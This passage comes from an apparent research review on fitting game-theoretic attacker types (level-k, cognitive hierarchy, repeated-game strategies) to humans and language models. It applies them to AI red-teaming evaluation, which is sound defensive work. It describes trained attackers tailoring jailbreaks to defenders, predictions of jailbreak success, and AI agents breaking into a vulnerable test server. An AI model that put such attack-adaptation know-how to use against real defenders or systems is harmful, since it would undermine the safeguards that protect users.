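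Most students chose 19 or 20, which would imply either no reasoning or nine steps of it. The messages suggest, more simply, that the level-0 anchor was wrong. Only 12 of the 31 students classified as level 0 chose 20, and other students' beliefs about level 0 did not match how those 31 actually played.

### Different models for different people

Iriberri, Kovarik and Garcia-Pola (2016), in *Non-Equilibrium Play in Centipede Games*, found that level-k reasoning and quantal response equilibrium (QRE) can each correctly describe how some people play, but not the same people. In a centipede game, two players alternate turns, and on each turn a player either takes a payoff, which ends the game, or passes. Taking now pays a player less than taking on a later turn, but more than passing and having the other player take next. In equilibrium, the first player ends the game immediately, which people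 rarely do in the standard version.

Iriberri and colleagues had 151 people choose complete plans for 16 versions of the game, picked so that the candidate models made different predictions. In one version 4% of first movers took immediately, and in another, where the total payoff shrank with every pass, 64% did. An analyst with data from only that version could easily have labeled most of the first movers equilibrium players.

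A mixture model assigned 63% of people to level-k types, 27% to QRE, 8% to equilibrium and 3% to a small nonstrategic type. Iriberri and colleagues report that this mixture also predicted choices in centipede games outside the sample used to fit it.

The broad division was stable, but the split between levels depended on how errors were modeled. When all errors were assumed to be equally likely, 31% of people were at level 1 and 21% at level 2. When costly errors were assumed to be rarer, the shares were 43% and 8%. The estimates with equally likely errors also imply that a level-1 player follows the level-1 plan in only about 55% of games, compared with 25% for someone choosing at random.

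### Predicting groups and predicting individuals

Group behavior can be much steadier. In the first round of Nagel's two-thirds game, the average guess was 36.7. The students of Wang and colleagues, about three decades later, suggested 36.6 on average. (A 2014 experiment with the same team design had an average of 43.9, so the number isn't a constant of human nature.)

Cooper and colleagues tested group prediction more directly by fitting their models to four kinds of game and then predicting average prices in the pricing game, which they had left out of the fitting.

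| Own percentage | Rival's percentage | Actual average price | Predicted, fixed levels only | Predicted, changing levels allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 131.0 | 131.3 | 129.5 |
| 20% | 80% | 133.3 | 133.2 | 133.2 |
| 80% | 20% | 157.2 | 161.6 | 161.3 |
| 80% | 80% | 164.1 | 163.0 | 164.7 |

The model with fixed levels did about as well as the other model, although it described most students incorrectly. To predict an average, a model only needs the right share of choices at each level, regardless of who makes them. Kline's point about people who switch between rules also applies here, because the totals look the same whether each person keeps one level or changes it.

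For the same reason, a model that predicts pooled human choices well, such as those Wright and Leyton-Brown compared, may still fail to describe any one player. Predicting group choices depends on the share of each type staying similar from game to game. In Georganas and colleagues' guessing games, the share of level-1 choices ranged from 37% to 71%.

A useful individual label should therefore predict a person's play better than the group's behavior does. In the undercutting games, predicting that people would keep their level was right 57.6% of the time, compared with about 33% for predicting the most common category for everyone. In the guessing games, predicting that people would keep their level was right 34.7% of the time, compared with 49% for predicting level 1 for everyone. Whatever level a student had shown in one guessing game, level 1 was the most likely level in the next, so the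 label never changed the best forecast.

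## Type models fitted to language models

A language model is a better stand-in for a trained attacker than a person is. Researchers have fitted reasoning levels, programs and repeated-game strategies to language models, but most of those language models were playing economic games rather than carrying out attacks.

### Same level, different memory

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with people at repeated rock-paper-scissors. The human data came from an earlier experiment in which 411 people made about 129,000 choices in 300-round games against 15 bots. Seven of the bots follow a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as moving from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. The other eight look for patterns in the player's moves and play whatever beats the move they predict. Gemini 2.5 Pro,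 Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and the smaller GPT OSS 120B each played 20 games against every bot, for 90,000 choices per model.

The two Gemini models and GPT-5.1 won more often than people did. People eventually reached a similar win rate against the fixed-rule bots, but took longer. GPT OSS 120B got worse as the games went on.

To find out why, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to raise its score. Each program reads the moves and result of the last round, updates its memory and assigns a probability to each possible next move. Programs scored well if they predicted games they had not been fitted to and were simple enough to read.

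The best programs predicted moves significantly better than a hand-built behavioral economics model that combines learning from rewards with forecasts of the opponent. They also did at least as well as a neural network, which is much harder to interpret. For each player, Wang and colleagues picked the simplest program that predicted almost as well as the best one.

They also tested each program on the other players' data, after refitting its parameters. The program for people predicted the language models worse than the models' own programs did, and the reverse was also true. But the programs for the three stronger models were nearly interchangeable.

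Each program has two parts. One learns the value of each move from past rewards, and the other predicts the opponent's next move from the opponent's past moves. The table shows how many numbers each part stores.

| | People | GPT OSS 120B | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of the opponent | 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Values of own moves | 27 | 3 | 27 | 27 |
| Learns from moves it didn't play | no | yes | yes | yes |

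Wang and colleagues classify all five players as level 1, because every program predicts the opponent without accounting for the possibility that the opponent is predicting it too. They inferred this from the structure of the programs and did not estimate a level. The results against the pattern-seeking bots are consistent with this classification. Those bots are also level 1, so a level-2 player could exploit them, but even the strongest models barely beat random play against the hardest two.

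The differences in the table matter more than the shared level. The bot that cycles through rock, paper and scissors plays each move about a third of the time, so three numbers that record only how often it has played each move give no useful forecast. With nine numbers, a player can record what the bot plays after each of its moves, and one who knows that paper usually follows rock can win about 90% of rounds. People can still learn to beat this bot through the other part of their program, which learns which moves score well after each combination of moves, but that takes more experience.

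The same could happen with attackers. Suppose a defender guards attack families A, B and C in a fixed rotation. A level-1 attacker that tracks only how often the defender guards each family would find no weakness, while a level-1 attacker that tracks the order could predict which families will be unguarded next.

The comparison with people has two weaknesses. The language models received the full history of the game before every move, whereas people saw only the latest round and had to remember the rest. The models' larger forecasts may be partly due to this extra information. Wang and colleagues also fitted one set of parameters to all the people together, so the human program describes an average and may miss individuals who track more.

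### One model, many levels

*CHBench* estimates levels directly by fitting a level-k and a cognitive hierarchy model, with levels 0 to 3, to the play of six language models from 2024. Each language model played 30 rounds of each of four classic games and 11 randomly generated ones. In some runs, it could consult an advisor, which was a copy of itself, or see the record of earlier rounds. The table gives average levels.

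| | Level-k | Cognitive hierarchy | Level-k, with advisor | Level-k, with record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 1.46 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.05 | 1.22 | 0.57 | 1.09 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 1.03 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.13 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 1.54 |
| Qwen-max | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 1.15 |
| GPT-4o | 1.10 | 1.25 | 0.60 | 1.18 |

CHBench concludes that its measure is robust because a model's average level varied little from one opponent to another. In the basic version, though, the prompt contained no information about the opponent, so the model had nothing to adapt to. When models could see the record, DeepSeek's level varied across opponents with a standard deviation of 0.27, about half the gap between the highest and lowest of the six models in that condition.

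The ranking also depends on the theory. Llama has the highest level under level-k but is well behind GPT-4o and Gemini under the cognitive hierarchy. This may be because the data can't determine all the parameters. The level-k version has six free parameters per player (three for the shares of the four levels and three error rates), and its likelihood formula covers one game at a time. If a game has only two actions, 30 choices reduce to a single proportion, which many combinations of shares and error rates would fit equally well. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, levels 1, 2 and 3 all defect, so a player's choices can't distinguish between them.

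Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, tested 22 models on 13 games, with 30 trials per game. They used a version of truncated quantal response, in which players who reason further also respond more precisely to payoffs. It has two parameters, the average level τ and a factor γ that sets how quickly precision rises with level. Jia and colleagues estimated both separately for each game. These are some of the average levels:

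| | Zero-sum game | Cooperation game | Mixed-motive game | Signaling game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | 4.74 | 2.80 | 0.14 | 3.98 |
| GPT-o3-mini | 1.31 | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.08 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.08 | 3.55 | 2.72 | 3.08 |
| GPT-4o | 1.54 | 0.60 | 1.67 | 3.59 |

GPT-o1 has the highest estimated reasoning level of the 22 models in the zero-sum game but one of the lowest in the mixed-motive game, which resembles a prisoner's dilemma. DeepSeek-R1's estimated level is high in the cooperation game but near zero in the zero-sum game, which is the closest of these games to red teaming. An evaluator who measured DeepSeek-R1 only in the cooperation game would wrongly expect it to reason deeply in the zero-sum game.

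Some of this variation probably comes from the method. A model that cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma because it cares about the other player's payoff will look as if it barely reasons, since every level above 0 favors defecting. In one coordination game, six models have the same high estimate, 4.225. Jia and colleagues say that such ties often occur when models consistently choose the optimal strategy. If all 30 of a model's choices are the same, they may show that it is above level 0, but not how far above.

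The estimated level also depended on the prompt. Asking Claude 3 Opus to reason step by step raised its estimated level in the zero-sum game from 1.13 to 4.26 and lowered it in the cooperation game from 3.39 to 0.27. GPT-4o's estimated level was higher when the prompt described the model as female than as male.

### Whether a model keeps its level during a game

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* proposes that a language model picks a level when it recognizes the kind of game and keeps that level throughout. The study used six sizes of one model family, Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In the repeated game, four players chose each round how many of their 20 tokens to put into a common fund, as in the experiments that Fallucchi and colleagues reanalyzed. Each player does best by contributing nothing, although the group does best if everyone contributes.

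People in this game typically start by contributing about half their tokens and then give less over time. In the comparison data, their contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round. The models' contributions rose slightly on average at every model size. The largest model gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it had a known one. But it generally did not cut its contribution in the final round, even when told in the prompt that the round was the last. The study therefore concludes that the model responds to the general kind of game and doesn't work backward from the end.

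The flat contributions are weaker evidence of a fixed level than they seem, because each model played with copies of itself. When all the copies give about the same amount, even a player that adjusts to others has little reason to change. The largest model did adjust when the researcher told it what the others would contribute on average. It gave 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more for each extra token from them, which is close to how people respond. A fairer test would put the model in a group whose contributions fall and check whether it also gives less.

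The lack of a final-round drop in cooperation doesn't have this problem, but it may be specific to small models, because the study cites a benchmark in which larger models stop cooperating in the last round.

The study also had the models play Nagel's guessing game once. Larger models mostly gave lower answers, which would suggest more steps of reasoning, but the largest model answered 44.44 at every sampling temperature (the setting that controls randomness). That answer is less than one step of reasoning from a starting guess of 50, but exactly two steps from 100. It is also the cutoff after two rounds of ruling out unreasonable guesses, so the model may have been repeating a step from a textbook explanation.

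The 3-billion-parameter model answered about 0.9 with its weights stored in 4 bits each, 44.5 with 8 bits and 39.2 with 16. The first answer is near the equilibrium, and the other two are less than one step of reasoning from 50. In the other game, precision made no systematic difference across the models. But in this case compressing the model changed its label, so an evaluator should classify an attacker in the form that will run.

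### Famous games and unfamiliar numbers

Studies cited by Zhang and Sarkar suggest that a correct answer in a well-known game may come from memory. CHBench argues that classic games can't leak into training because each is a class of games whose results depend on the payoffs. But one of its printed examples uses the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, which Robert Axelrod used in his famous prisoner's dilemma tournaments around 1980. Its 11 random games are a better safeguard against memorized answers.

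In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, presented as a criminal interrogation with penalties to minimize. They multiplied every penalty by one of ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000. This is like switching from dollars to cents, so a player who cares only about the penalties should behave the same way at every scale. They ran 10,000 games with five models, in five languages and with instructions to be cooperative or selfish.

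All five models changed their behavior with the scale factor. Cooperation ranged from 27% to 91% for Grok 4.20 and from 37% to 45% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A model that recalled a single textbook answer or worked only from the incentives would have behaved the same at every scale, so neither explanation is enough on its own.

Noisy responses don't explain the pattern either. In a logit model with fixed precision, larger payoffs should move a player toward defection, which is the better choice in any single round. But Grok and GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated more as the penalties grew from very small to ordinary values.

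The scale also changed the effect of instructions. When no penalty exceeded 1, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cooperated 46 percentage points less under the cooperative instruction than under the selfish one. At larger scales, it cooperated 22 points more under the cooperative instruction. Han and colleagues do not identify the cause, and their design cannot separate the effect of the numbers' size from the effect of how they are written.

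Some descriptions of a model's strategy may still predict its moves well after the payoffs change. When Wang and colleagues multiplied the rock-paper-scissors payoffs by ten, the program fitted to Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted the model's moves only slightly less well. They tested only one scaling factor and one model. An evaluator could run the same check on an attacker by rescaling any success rates in its prompt.

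### Recognizing strategies in repeated games

For repeated games, the candidate types are whole strategies such as tit for tat. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100-round prisoner's dilemmas against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. They used a mixture method to estimate how well each of several known strategies explained the models' choices.

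Llama 3 best matched grim trigger, which cooperates until the opponent defects once and then defects forever. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 also matched grim trigger against uncooperative opponents, but they matched unconditional cooperation when the opponent cooperated more than about 60% of the time. This change could mean that the models switch strategies, or that they follow a single rule that was not among the candidate strategies, such as cooperating whenever the opponent has cooperated in most of the recent rounds.

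The amount of history in the prompt also affected how Llama 2 played. Against an opponent that always defected, it learned to defect within about ten rounds. It continued to defect when the prompt contained only the last ten rounds, but when the prompt contained the whole game, it gradually returned to cooperating and cooperated fully after round 50. An analyst could therefore assign it different strategies depending on how much history the prompt contained.

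Another approach is to train a neural network to recognize strategies. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, trained one on simulated games between players following four rules: always cooperate, always defect, tit for tat, and win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats an action after a good result and switches after a bad one. The network identified the correct rule about 94% of the time when 5% of moves were random errors. The researchers then applied it to language models and kept only labels with a probability above 0.9. For Mistral Large, 30% of the labels were tit for tat.

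The 94% applies only to players that follow one of the four rules. If a language model follows none of them, the network can confidently misclassify it, as a mixture model can when a type is missing. The paper's findings on prompt language also conflict. The main text reports the most unconditional defection with Arabic prompts, but the appendix reports the most with English prompts.

Han and colleagues, a team that overlaps with this one, dealt with the problem by first checking which of the four rules fitted each player's moves exactly. They then sorted the results by whether one rule, several rules or none fitted. A neural network chose a label only when the check left it undecided.

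Most of the games matched none of the rules. At the larger scales, 54% of the results for Qwen3 235B fitted exactly one rule, but only 3.5% of those for Claude Haiku 4.5 did. About 95% of the tit-for-tat labels and 97% of the win-stay, lose-shift labels came from games that no rule fitted. Han and colleagues therefore say that a label shows only which rule the play resembles. The same caution probably applies to the labels of Huynh and colleagues, since both studies used ten-round games and the same four rules.

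The rules are especially hard to separate in games between copies of the same model, because always cooperate, tit for tat, and win-stay, lose-shift all fit a game of unbroken cooperation. This may explain why a single rule fitted Grok's games less often at larger scales than at the smallest ones, even though its play came closer to the four rules at the largest scale.

A scripted opponent could separate these three rules by defecting once, for example in round 3, and cooperating in every other round. The following table shows what each rule does after that defection.

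| | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | cooperates | cooperates |
| Tit for tat | defects | cooperates |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | defects | defects |

Win-stay, lose-shift defects again in round 5 because defecting against a cooperator in round 4 gave it the best possible result. An evaluator could script a defender in the same way, for instance to block an attack family once and then stop blocking it.

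### Repeating an attack 100 times

These studies classify models in games with a few clearly defined actions. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) measured how repeatable models' behavior is in actual attacks. Four models each made 100 attempts to break into the same test server, which had three deliberately vulnerable services. In each attempt, the model could take up to 25 steps, choosing a command and seeing the result each time. The models were general-purpose ones following a prompt, with no special attack training.

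| | All services compromised | Distinct strategies in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85% | 48 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56% | 98 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25% | 69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61% | 28 |

Claude's count isn't comparable with the others because service failures at its provider cut 39 of its runs short, and an oversight in the test software made it run at a higher sampling temperature. The other three models ran at the same fairly low temperature, and their counts still differ by a factor of two.

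A model with a high count can still be predictable in some respects. GPT-4o-mini almost never repeated a whole strategy, but it attacked the file server first in 82% of runs, so two of its runs chosen at random would start with the same target at least two thirds of the time (0.82² ≈ 0.67). Qwen attacked the file server first in 63% of runs, while Gemini and Claude usually began with the web services. An analyst who treated each complete sequence as an action would have almost no repeated choices to fit a type to, but the first target alone distinguishes some of the models.

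Some of the regularity came from the test software, whose prompt listed the phases of an attack and included an instruction to move on when stuck. The software also gave Qwen access to its full history but showed the other three models only about the last five exchanges. Qwen tried passwords found on one service against another in 57% of runs. GPT-4o-mini did so in 49% despite its short history, while Gemini and Claude never did. Erdem's design can't separate the effect of history length from other differences between the models.

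## What typed attacker models would add to safety evaluation

An evaluator with reliable labels for attacker types could use them to forecast which attacks a new defender will face and how attackers will respond to a fix, to state which attackers a test covered, and to set defenses against a known mix of types. There are no studies on trained red-team attackers, so the closest evidence comes from wildlife patrols, small reinforcement learning games, and simpler methods of predicting attack success.

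### Attacks on a new defender

If an attacker uses family a with probability p(a), and that family works against defender d with probability s(a, d), its expected success rate is

Σ_a p(a) s(a, d)

A type predicts p(a), the probability that the attacker chooses attack a, but the evaluator still has to measure s(a, d), the attack's success rate against the new defender d. The type is useful only if p(a) depends on the defender, and p(a) doesn't if a trained attacker learns nothing about the defender it faces. But GPT-Red learned to tailor its attacks to nine different defenders, and forecasting the choices of an attacker like that requires a rule for how they change with the defender.

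Other methods predict the overall success rate without any p(a). Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, paired 22 attackers with 29 targets, more than 600 combinations in all, and measured each model's capability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a general multiple-choice test. The attackers were open models following four published attack methods, after the researchers had removed their safety training. The capability gap is

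gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). The researchers fitted a line for each target, and the median line was

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

Within 25 attempts per task, an attacker would succeed on about 31% of tasks against a target with the same score. Within the same limit, an attacker that scores 60% would succeed on about 8% of tasks against a target that scores 80%, and on about 71% if the scores were reversed. A curve fitted only to one family of open models also closely matched the success rates against newer reasoning models from Google and OpenAI.

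The method has known exceptions. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their scores implied. Panfilov and colleagues also warn that training a weak model specifically to attack could make it a much stronger attacker without changing its test score. In *MAGIC* (2026), a trained attacker did substantially better than an untrained Qwen2.5-7B attacker against every ordinary defender. Against the defender it had trained with, it lost most of this advantage and could even do slightly worse than the untrained attacker, a reversal that no single score for attacking skill can explain.

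Another rival approach uses the defender's answers to predict how vulnerable it is. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, embedded the answers of 79 models to the same prompts and predicted the success rate of attacks on a new model from the rates for the models that answered most like it. They also tried a Rasch model, a method from educational testing that assigns each model an ability and each prompt a difficulty. With only five prompts, the Rasch model's predictions were off by 12.5 percentage points on average. Combining it with the embeddings and the raw success rate on those five prompts reduced the error to 10.8 points. Harmless prompts worked about as well for prediction as typical harmful ones.

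Helm and colleagues predict how a model responds to a fixed collection of attacks, so their method doesn't allow for an attacker that changes its approach. It could still reduce the work of making typed forecasts by estimating s(a, d) from a few prompts. An evaluator would need to sort attacks by attack family, though, whereas the researchers sorted them by harmful topic.

Neither rival approach predicts which family an attacker will use. In the A-B-C game, a level-1 attacker succeeds 10% of the time against a defender that always guards A, and a level-2 attacker succeeds 50% of the time. If the two attackers have the same test score, the capability gap gives the same forecast for both, so knowing each attacker's type could improve the forecast.

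### Where attackers go after a fix

Suppose a developer retrains the A-B-C defender so that an unguarded A attack succeeds 30% of the time instead of 60%, and the attackers learn the new success rates. Against random guarding, A now succeeds 23% of the time and B 37%, so level-1 attackers switch from A to B. The level-1 defender assumes all three attacks are equally likely, so it now guards B, the most dangerous one. Level-2 attackers expect this and switch from B to C.

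A population with 70% level-1 and 30% level-2 attackers would therefore go from 70% A and 30% B to 70% B and 30% C. An analyst with only the old attack texts might expect everyone to end up on B, the one other family in use. The typed forecast instead predicts that the level-2 attackers will abandon B, even though the fix didn't affect it, and switch to C, which nobody had used. Data could refute both predictions.

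Attackers that learn from their own results could respond differently. Evidence about such attackers comes from security games, in which a defender with limited resources protects some targets and an attacker picks one. De Nittis and Trovò (2016), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games*, describe a model called SHARP that predicts how human attackers adapt from round to round. It is based on two regularities. People who succeeded against one kind of target tended to attack similar targets in the next round, and people who failed tended to avoid similar ones. SHARP scores each kind of target in each round as

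(successes − failures) / (successes + failures)

and averages these scores over rounds to estimate how attractive the target has become. Three successes and one failure give a score of 0.5. A red-team attacker that followed this rule would have no reason to leave B after a fix to A, as long as B kept working. The same fix could therefore help to distinguish a level-2 attacker from one that repeats what has worked.

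Field data suggest that real attackers move too. *Game Theory on the Ground* (Xu, Perrault and colleagues, 2020) studied poaching and ranger patrols in two Ugandan national parks from 2010 to 2016. It divided each park into one-kilometer squares and modeled the chance of detecting illegal activity in each, controlling for the distance rangers currently patrolled there and the square's attractiveness to poachers. One standard deviation more patrolling in one year lowered the odds of detecting illegal activity the next year by about a quarter. Past detections had a larger effect. They usually meant that rangers had removed snares, and poachers notice missing snares but rarely meet rangers.

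Detections in neighboring squares, by contrast, predicted more poaching. Xu and colleagues conclude that poachers move to nearby areas. That is plausible, but a gang working across a whole area would produce the same pattern without any displacement. The estimates for the two parks are also surprisingly similar, with some identical to three decimal places, so their exact sizes may not be reliable. To detect displacement between attack families, an evaluator would need to measure success on neighboring families before and after a fix, as well as on the repaired family.

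### Which attackers a test covered

A safety report could state that a defender resisted several hundred attacks from each of ten families. With type labels, it could also state whether any of the attackers expected the defender to guard the obvious family and therefore chose another. In the A-B-C game, a defender that always guards A would look safe if every attacker in the test were level 1, because their attacks would succeed 10% of the time. A level-2 attacker would succeed against the same defender half the time.

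To make such a statement, the evaluator must first establish each attacker's type, using several defenders chosen to separate the types. The label also has to include skill, because a defender that resists a weak level-2 attacker may fail against a strong one. Zhu (2025), in *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI*, uses "type" in this broader sense when reviewing cybersecurity games, where a player's private type can include its expertise, threat level and biases. A useful coverage table would therefore have reasoning levels as rows and capability levels as columns, with the number of independently trained attackers in each cell.

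Typed attacker models would add to a list of attack clusters without replacing it. Two level-2 attackers can both use false authority but write very different messages, and a defender may resist only one of them. Testing a defender against every level also doesn't cover attackers whose type isn't among the types being tested.

### Defending against a known mix

Suppose an evaluator knows that 70% of the attackers in the original A-B-C game are level 1 and 30% are level 2, and that they make no errors. The first group uses A and the second uses B. If the defender always guards A, the overall success rate is

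0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.22

Guarding B would give the attackers a success rate of 0.45, and guarding C 0.57. The equilibrium defense, which guards A, B and C with probabilities 0.49, 0.36 and 0.15, gives 0.355 whatever the attackers do. A defender who knows the types can guard A and lower the rate to 0.22, a drop of 13.5 percentage points. But an attacker that notices the constant guard on A can switch to B and succeed half the time, 14.5 points more often than under the equilibrium defense.

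The defender can also split its time between guarding A and guarding B. If it guards A 75% of the time and B 25%, A succeeds 22.5% of the time, and B and C each succeed 40% of the time.

| Defense | Success of the 70/30 mix | Success of an attacker that adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 35.5% | 35.5% |
| A 75%, B 25% | 27.8% | 40% |
| Always A | 22% | 50% |

The middle row gains almost 8 points against the expected attackers and risks less than 5. To use it, the developer needs a defense that can be randomized, for example by choosing at random which additional filter checks a conversation.

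*Restricted Nash response*, a method developed for computer poker, makes this choice systematically. It assumes that the opponent follows the estimated model with probability p and otherwise does whatever is worst for the defender. The defender then minimizes

p × (success of the estimated mix) + (1 − p) × (success of the best attack)

In this game, the equilibrium defense is best if p is below about 0.36, and always guarding A is best if p is above about 0.63. In between, guarding A 75% of the time and B 25% is best. The evaluator needs to judge whether the attackers are more likely to keep their types or adapt, but doesn't need to know p exactly.

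*Safe opponent exploitation* sets a stricter standard. Over repeated play, the defender must do at least as well on average as the equilibrium guarantees, so it can risk only what the opponent has already given away through mistakes. In the A-B-C game, the defender could never depart from equilibrium, because A, B and C all succeed 35.5% of the time against the equilibrium defense. Even an attacker that predictably uses A every time gives nothing away. If there were also a family D that succeeded 20% of the time whatever the defender guarded, each D attack would give away 15.5 percentage points, more than the 14.5 the defender risks by guarding A for one round.

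A third method handles uncertainty about the mix by choosing the defense with the best *worst case over a set of mixes*. If 7 out of 10 independently trained attackers were level 1, a 95% confidence interval for their share of the wider population would run from about 35% to 93%. Always guarding A is the best defense only if that share is above 44%. The defense with the best worst case over this interval guards A 56% of the time and B 44%, so that A and B each succeed 32.2% of the time whatever the mix, only three points better than the equilibrium. If 35 out of 50 attackers were level 1, the interval would be roughly 55% to 82%. Always guarding A would then be best, and attackers would succeed at most 28% of the time.

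This method protects against a wrong estimate of the shares but not against an attacker outside the set. C succeeds 40% of the time against the 56–44 defense.

De Nittis and Trovò describe a related method from security games, MATCH. When an attacker departs from its best choice, MATCH limits the defender's loss to a fixed multiple of the attacker's loss. This limit would be unnecessary in a zero-sum game, where an attacker's mistake always helps the defender. In red teaming, an attacker's mistake could hurt both sides, for example if a clumsy attack fails but still makes the defender abandon the user's task.

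An attacker's apparent mistakes may be harder to exploit than they look. *Strategic Play By Resource-Bounded Agents in Security Games* (2023) uses limits on computation to explain seemingly irrational behavior, such as choosing each option in proportion to how often it pays off, and finds that this behavior can lead to better outcomes. A defender that treats it as an error could misjudge the attacker's next move.

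### Models of human attackers in patrol planning

Security games are the main test of whether behavioral models improve real defenses. In the usual version, the defender commits to a coverage probability for each target, and the attacker observes these probabilities before choosing, so it doesn't have to guess how the defender reasons. A red-team attacker that can test attack drafts is in a similar position, whereas the level-k model better fits an attacker writing its first attack against an unknown defender.

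A common model in this field is subjective utility quantal response (SUQR). It gives each target t the value

U(t) = w₁x_t + w₂R_t + w₃P_t

where x_t is the probability that the defender covers the target, R_t is the attacker's reward for success and P_t is the penalty for getting caught. The attacker then chooses among targets by the logit rule. The analyst estimates the three weights by maximum likelihood. For a red-team attacker, the targets would be attack families, and the weights would show how strongly it responds to a guard.

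De Nittis and Trovò report that SUQR predicted people's choices in laboratory games better than a model based on expected value. The experimenters had too little data on each person, so they fitted one set of weights to everyone, and the result supports a model of the average attacker rather than a division into types. In later experiments, the fitted weight on coverage was positive every time, as if people preferred guarded targets, although they mostly attacked targets with moderate or very low coverage. To fix this, researchers replaced the coverage probability with an S-shaped function of it, which treats low and medium probabilities as smaller than they are and high ones as larger. An evaluator who interpreted the original weight literally would have wrongly concluded that coverage attracts attackers.

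Field results are less favorable to SUQR. *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2015) tested several models on 655 poaching attacks recorded in Queen Elizabeth National Park in 2012. A model that doesn't assume a particular formula for the attacker's utility predicted the number of attacks on each target better than SUQR did. The data were very noisy, because rangers missed many attacks and researchers had to estimate the animal density and the patrol strategy. Evaluators would have much cleaner data on a trained attacker, since they can record every attempt and set the defense themselves. De Nittis and Trovò describe a method that learns a non-adaptive attacker's utilities from its responses to only three defense strategies, if the defender repeats each one often enough.

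Patrol planners have also found ways to use models that they don't fully trust. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019) estimates the uncertainty of each prediction of poachers' behavior and accounts for it when planning routes. In *Learning to Play Sequential Games versus Unknown Opponents* (2020), rangers start without knowing how poachers respond and learn while patrolling. But its simulated poachers always pick the target with the highest subjective utility, which makes their responses easier to learn than those of people or language models that sometimes choose an option with lower subjective utility.

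### Learners that track their opponent's level

A defender that faces the same attacker repeatedly can estimate the attacker's type during play. *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2019) extends the approach of *Reinforcement Learning under Threats* to do this. For each level of opponent, the learner keeps a separate estimate of how that opponent values its actions.

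In one experiment, a learner chose between two boxes. An opponent put a reward of 50 in the box the learner had been choosing less often and a loss of 50 in the other. A learner that ignored the opponent lost about 20 per round on average. A level-1 learner, which predicted the opponent from its recent choices, broke even. A level-2 learner won about 40.

The level-2 learner wrongly modeled its opponent as a level-1 reinforcement learner, when the opponent followed a simple running average of the learner's choices. The model still predicted well enough to be useful. Changing the rewards that the learner attributed to its opponent also made little difference.

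Errors about the opponent's level did more harm. When both players were level 2, they chose each box equally often and neither gained. A level-3 learner exploited a level-2 opponent but failed to exploit a level-1 opponent, because it modeled the opponent as level 2. Gallego and colleagues then gave the learner models of both level-1 and level-2 opponents, and it weighted each model by the number of times that model had correctly predicted the opponent's action. The learner soon put most of the weight on the correct level and played well.

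The learners also played chicken, a game in which each player prefers to stand firm while the other gives way, but both lose heavily if neither gives way. A level-2 learner beat one adaptive opponent that had exploited a level-1 learner. Against another opponent, which tries to steer what the other player learns, the level-2 learner kept waiting for it to give way, and both received the worst payoff, −4. A learner that tracked several types identified this opponent as one that would not give way, so it gave way itself and received −2, the best payoff available.

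These results support considering several attacker types instead of committing to one. But the games had very few actions, and the learner saw every action and reward of its opponent, including during the long training period. Also, when none of the models predicts an action, the learner leaves all the counts unchanged, so it can keep a high weight on one type even while every model fails. A defender that used this method should therefore also track how often all its models are wrong, and return to a safer defense when that rate rises.

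### A test that could decide between types and clusters

An evaluator could test whether types predict better than clusters by classifying the same attackers both ways and comparing forecasts of behavior held out from both methods. The attackers should come from several training methods, with many independent runs of each. Only some should get information about the defender, since a type can hardly help with attackers that get none. Training a few attackers against opponents of a known level would test whether the type model can recover labels the experimenters already know.

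1. *Classify.* Run every attacker against a first set of defenders. Fit types to the families it chooses in its first drafts, and cluster the texts of the same attempts. The analyst has to fix the list of types, the anchors, the encoder and the clustering settings before seeing any results from the next steps.
2. *Predict new defenders.* Measure how well each family works against a set of held-out defenders, and give this information to both methods. Each method then has to state the probability that the attacker will use each family, and the probability that an attempt will succeed.
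3. *Predict the response to a fix.* Pick a family at random, train some of the held-out defenders to resist it, and give the attackers a fixed amount of feedback or further training. Collect new forecasts before observing the attackers again. Choosing the family at random ensures that the test includes fixes to attacks that were rarely used.

The comparison should be fair to the cluster method. For instance, the analyst could use the first set of defenders to learn how attackers in each cluster respond when a family becomes less effective. Clusters based on each attacker's choices against different defenders, similar to the contribution profiles of Fallucchi and colleagues, would be a stronger baseline than clusters of texts.

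Both methods also have to beat simple baselines. The baseline for success is a forecast from the capability gap alone. The gap doesn't predict which families an attacker chooses, so the baseline for family choice is the average mix of families across the other attackers.

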